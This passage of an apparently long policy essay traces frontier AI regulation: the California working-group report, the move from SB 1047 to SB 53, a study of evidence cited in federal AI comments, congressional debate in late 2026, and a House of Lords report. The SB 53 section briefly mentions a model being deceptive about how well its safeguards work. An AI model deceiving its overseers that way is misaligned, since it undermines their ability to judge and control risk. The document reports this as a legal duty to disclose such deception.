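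The group published its findings on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report sets out eight principles and does not argue for or against any particular bill. Several of the principles aim to generate evidence by having companies publish more about their systems, protecting whistleblowers and outside testers in law, and collecting reports of harm after release. The report describes thresholds, such as the amount of computation used in training, as "often imperfect but necessary tools", a milder view than the one in Newsom's veto message.

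The California Report on Frontier AI Policy takes the opposite position from Lofgren and Eshoo on expert disagreement. It states that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm and that California will "nonetheless" need to develop ways to govern AI. It counts predictions, simulations and historical cases as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. A governor who follows this definition of evidence can act before a disaster occurs and while experts such as Hinton and LeCun still disagree.

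The group released a draft in March 2025, asked for comments, and summarized the criticism and its own changes in the final version. It also wrote there that the evidence on AI helping novices with weapons, and on loss of control, had grown since the draft. The report is still open to criticism for leaving out jobs and the environmental harm from data centres, which Lofgren had listed among the harms already supported by evidence. Those who fear catastrophe can also object that its principles are too general. Almost nobody would reject the first, that policy should balance benefits and material risks, and a legislator could cite it to support either a strong law or a weak one.

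By Pielke's definitions, Li acted as an issue advocate in August 2024 and took a role closer to an honest broker's in the working group. There is nothing wrong with doing both, but a government that wants an honest broker would do better to appoint leaders from each side than to rely on reviewers for balance, since reviewers can comment on a draft but don't decide what it includes.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

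Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, had presented the bill as putting the working group's recommendations into law. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the main duties in the earlier bill that Wiener left out of the new one.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
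| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | Safety protocol, protection against theft, ability to shut the model down | No such duties |
| Release | Not allowed if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
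| Safety plan | Publish it with redactions and follow it | The same, for large developers only |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Deception by a model | No specific duty | Report it if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the computing cost, then 30 per cent, plus damages | Up to $1 million for a violation |
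| Whistleblowers | Legal protection | Legal protection |
| Updates | An agency and a nine-member board set the computing thresholds | A state department recommends changes to legislators each year |

SB 53 mostly keeps the provisions that produce information and drops those that could stop a model. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the law makes developers plan for and report severe risks without making them liable for what others do with their models. A new rule requires developers to tell the state if they find that a model has been deceptive about how well its safeguards work in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

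Researchers who had disagreed about SB 1047 accepted the later bill, SB 53. In a statement printed in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Russell, who had supported SB 1047, urged Newsom to sign and complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Companies also had less to object to. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains that most of them already published safety policies, though inconsistently, and that the bill would require them to publish and follow these policies.

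The experts did not decide everything in the bill. In 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, to put the working group's advice on outside assessment into effect. The late start would have given a new auditing industry time to grow. By the committee's next analysis, the requirement had been removed. The Assembly listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The final law therefore contained what researchers of different views could accept, but not the audits, which the governor's own experts had pointed towards and the bill's opponents disliked.

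Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law has no dedicated regulator and requires no continuous checks on safeguards. But Lily Li, a lawyer, told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that consumers might use a company's disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that ignored its published safety plan could then face these lawsuits as well as a state fine.

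### Whether expert division or lobbying explains the veto

The simplest account of the veto is that companies lobbied and Newsom gave in. Opponents of the bill "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi, according to KQED, and business groups asked for a veto. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The later removal of the audits also fits this account, because opponents wanted it and the experts' advice pointed towards some form of outside assessment.

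Other facts fit it less well. Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in the month before the veto, on subjects from deepfakes to watermarking. He rejected the argument, favoured by many companies, that a state should leave frontier models to Congress. A year later he signed a law on frontier AI. A governor who simply did what the industry wanted would probably have done none of this, though companies may have objected less to those bills.

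Expert division can't be the whole explanation either, because legislators had heard the same researchers and passed the bill by large majorities. The division made both decisions defensible, so it does not show why Newsom and the legislators decided differently. Personal politics may also explain some of the opposition. Politico reported that Pelosi might be opposing Wiener because he could run against her daughter for her seat, but Pelosi told KQED that her view had nothing to do with elections.

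Lobbyists also made use of the division among experts. Their most persuasive material was written by researchers, and business groups brought the researchers' arguments to far more politicians than would otherwise have read them. Most plausibly, concern for the state's AI industry made a veto attractive to Newsom, and the researchers' disagreement allowed him to justify it as a matter of evidence. He would have found it much harder to justify the veto that way if Li had supported the bill.

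### What evidence reaches federal agencies

SB 1047 would have let state officials set later computing thresholds and the rules for auditors, according to Inside Global Tech. Federal agencies also fill in the details of laws. They usually have to publish a proposal, invite written comments from the public, and consider those comments before issuing a rule. The comments are a record of the evidence each interest group gives regulators.

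Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied such comments in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November. They searched the federal government's official journal for proposals and requests for information about AI, each of which has its own file, or docket. They kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. Of the 13,698 comments in these dockets, they removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with mass mailings and files without readable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited and checked its output against about 100 comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

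A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length. The averages in the table follow from the ratios that Tran and colleagues report.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Share of cited research from the commenter's own organisation | Share of that own research not yet peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
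| Business | 4.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% |
| Government body | 8.6 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| University | 9.6 | 40.3% | 38.5% |

Individuals cited the fewest sources, about 2.5. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience while their associations make the legal case.

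Some scholars fear information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. There is little sign of this in these comments, since businesses supplied less documented evidence than any other type of organisation. But the study covers only public written comments, and companies also reach officials through private meetings, congressional testimony and the news.

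About 56 per cent of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. The top 5 per cent, 38 commenters, made 55 per cent of all self-citations. They included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. By Tran and colleagues' counts, universities cited their own research most often, although the researchers write in their discussion that businesses did. Businesses' self-citations stand out because nearly two-thirds are to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The researchers treat this as a lead for further work, and it rests on only 117 citations.

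Preprints made up 41.9 per cent of all citations to research. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers allowed for comment length and for organisations that commented several times. By the time of the study, 43.5 per cent of the preprints had passed peer review. The rest may still do so, since many are recent. Commenters of every type thus send AI regulators a great deal of research that no independent specialist has checked.

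The study's main conclusion is limited because Tran and colleagues did not record how a comment used a source or which policy it supported, and they can't say whether the citations influenced any regulator. They still describe civil society organisations as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates, because the civil society organisations cited every type of source more often. This uses Pielke's terms loosely, since a campaign group that cites forty papers in favour of a ban is still an issue advocate. To find honest brokers, researchers would have to read the comments and count how many options each one sets out.

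Regulators may also read evidence without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. It found that about two-thirds of an agency's references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. Leaving a question to an agency therefore doesn't guarantee that the rule will follow the best-documented argument.

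Elected politicians choose their evidence along party lines. In a 2025 study in Science, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang looked at the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks on each side of American politics. Only 5 per cent of the papers were cited by both sides. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because most papers are rarely cited, and a paper cited in only one document can't be shared. But it fits Sarewitz's claim that opposing sides can each assemble a body of real science. If the same is true of AI, a well-documented speech in Congress may reflect only the research that one party's staff have read.

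### Congress, September to December 2026

When Congress returned on 14 September, two days after Amodei's call for slower development, the experts its leaders cited were mostly company executives. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked for immediate action in line with what "leading AI voices" were saying. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, cited the same executives to argue against government action, saying that if they wanted to slow down, they should, and they didn't need the government to tell them to.

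Republican leaders based their doubts about regulation on values and rivalry with China rather than on the views of scientists such as LeCun, so a new study of AI risk would not have resolved those doubts. Johnson accepted that AI was "serious", but he warned that hasty regulation would lose the race with China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Other Republicans disagreed. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and Trump's adviser Steve Bannon called for restrictions on the technology.

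In the Senate, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on frontier testing, China's access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The companies were as divided as the researchers. OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described agreement on federal regulation that year as almost unimaginable, and Congress did not reach an agreement.

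House members had several competing plans:

- Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves and lawmakers to meet their chief executives.
- Steve Scalise and other Republican leaders supported broad limits on the states' power to regulate AI.
- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a national framework for frontier models.
- Another bipartisan bill would require a shutdown capability.
- Greg Casar backed Sanders's ban on superintelligence.

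Testimony in early December did not bring these plans closer together. Senators questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia about his own conduct and the risk that advanced chips might reach China. Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, argued that his actions showed why the industry could not police itself, the Associated Press reported. Her argument was about trust and did not depend on which scientists were right about superintelligence. The same week, Sanders told the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people thought AI was beyond human control. He was citing the experts he favoured, and many other knowledgeable people disagree.

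The leading proposals for 2027 include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. The last three resemble measures that *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* had jointly endorsed. Congress could therefore follow California and pass only what both camps accept. Whether a federal law should replace state laws is a harder question. AI researchers cannot settle it, because it depends on how much power states should have.

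Keith describes a debate on 1 December in which Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act, apparently the Obernolte–Trahan bill, that would block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Three years before he spoke, Wiener had not yet introduced SB 1047. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

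Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, replied that conflicting state laws already put firms in difficult positions. Some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He said small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too hard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, so that federal law would override state law only where the two directly conflicted. Trahan's November outline, which would let stricter state laws survive, is closer to Butler's position.

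A three-year block would also reduce the evidence available to Congress. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", and comparing California's reporting law with any audits that Utah adopts would show which rules produce useful information. Different state rules create the duplicated work that Schruers describes, but a federal law could reduce it by accepting one report in place of several. None of the three expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. Nat Purser, who favours compulsory audits, was more hopeful and saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress.

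### How a British committee weighed the testimony

American politicians have mostly used rival experts one at a time. In February 2024, the British House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee instead set out the conflicting evidence in one report, *Large language models and generative AI*, and reached its own view. The committee had heard from about 40 witnesses, who disagreed about how serious and how distant the worst risks were.

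The committee considered existential risk almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly likely not to within ten. It thought a smaller catastrophe, with thousands of deaths in Britain, was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It concluded that the government had concentrated too much on a narrow view of AI safety and should give more weight to economic opportunities and present harms. But it did not dismiss fears of catastrophe, and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to work out what the warning signs would be.

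This is more useful than quoting Li or Hinton alone because it shows readers which way the committee leaned, how confident it was and over what period. The committee also took a position without waiting for the experts to agree. However, its members were not specialists, and their forecasts may be no better than those of the witnesses they heard. Three years is also short compared with the time a government needs to write and enforce a law, so a low risk over that period is only a modest reason to delay one. The period ends in February 2027, and no publicly known AI incident has yet come close to the catastrophe the committee described.
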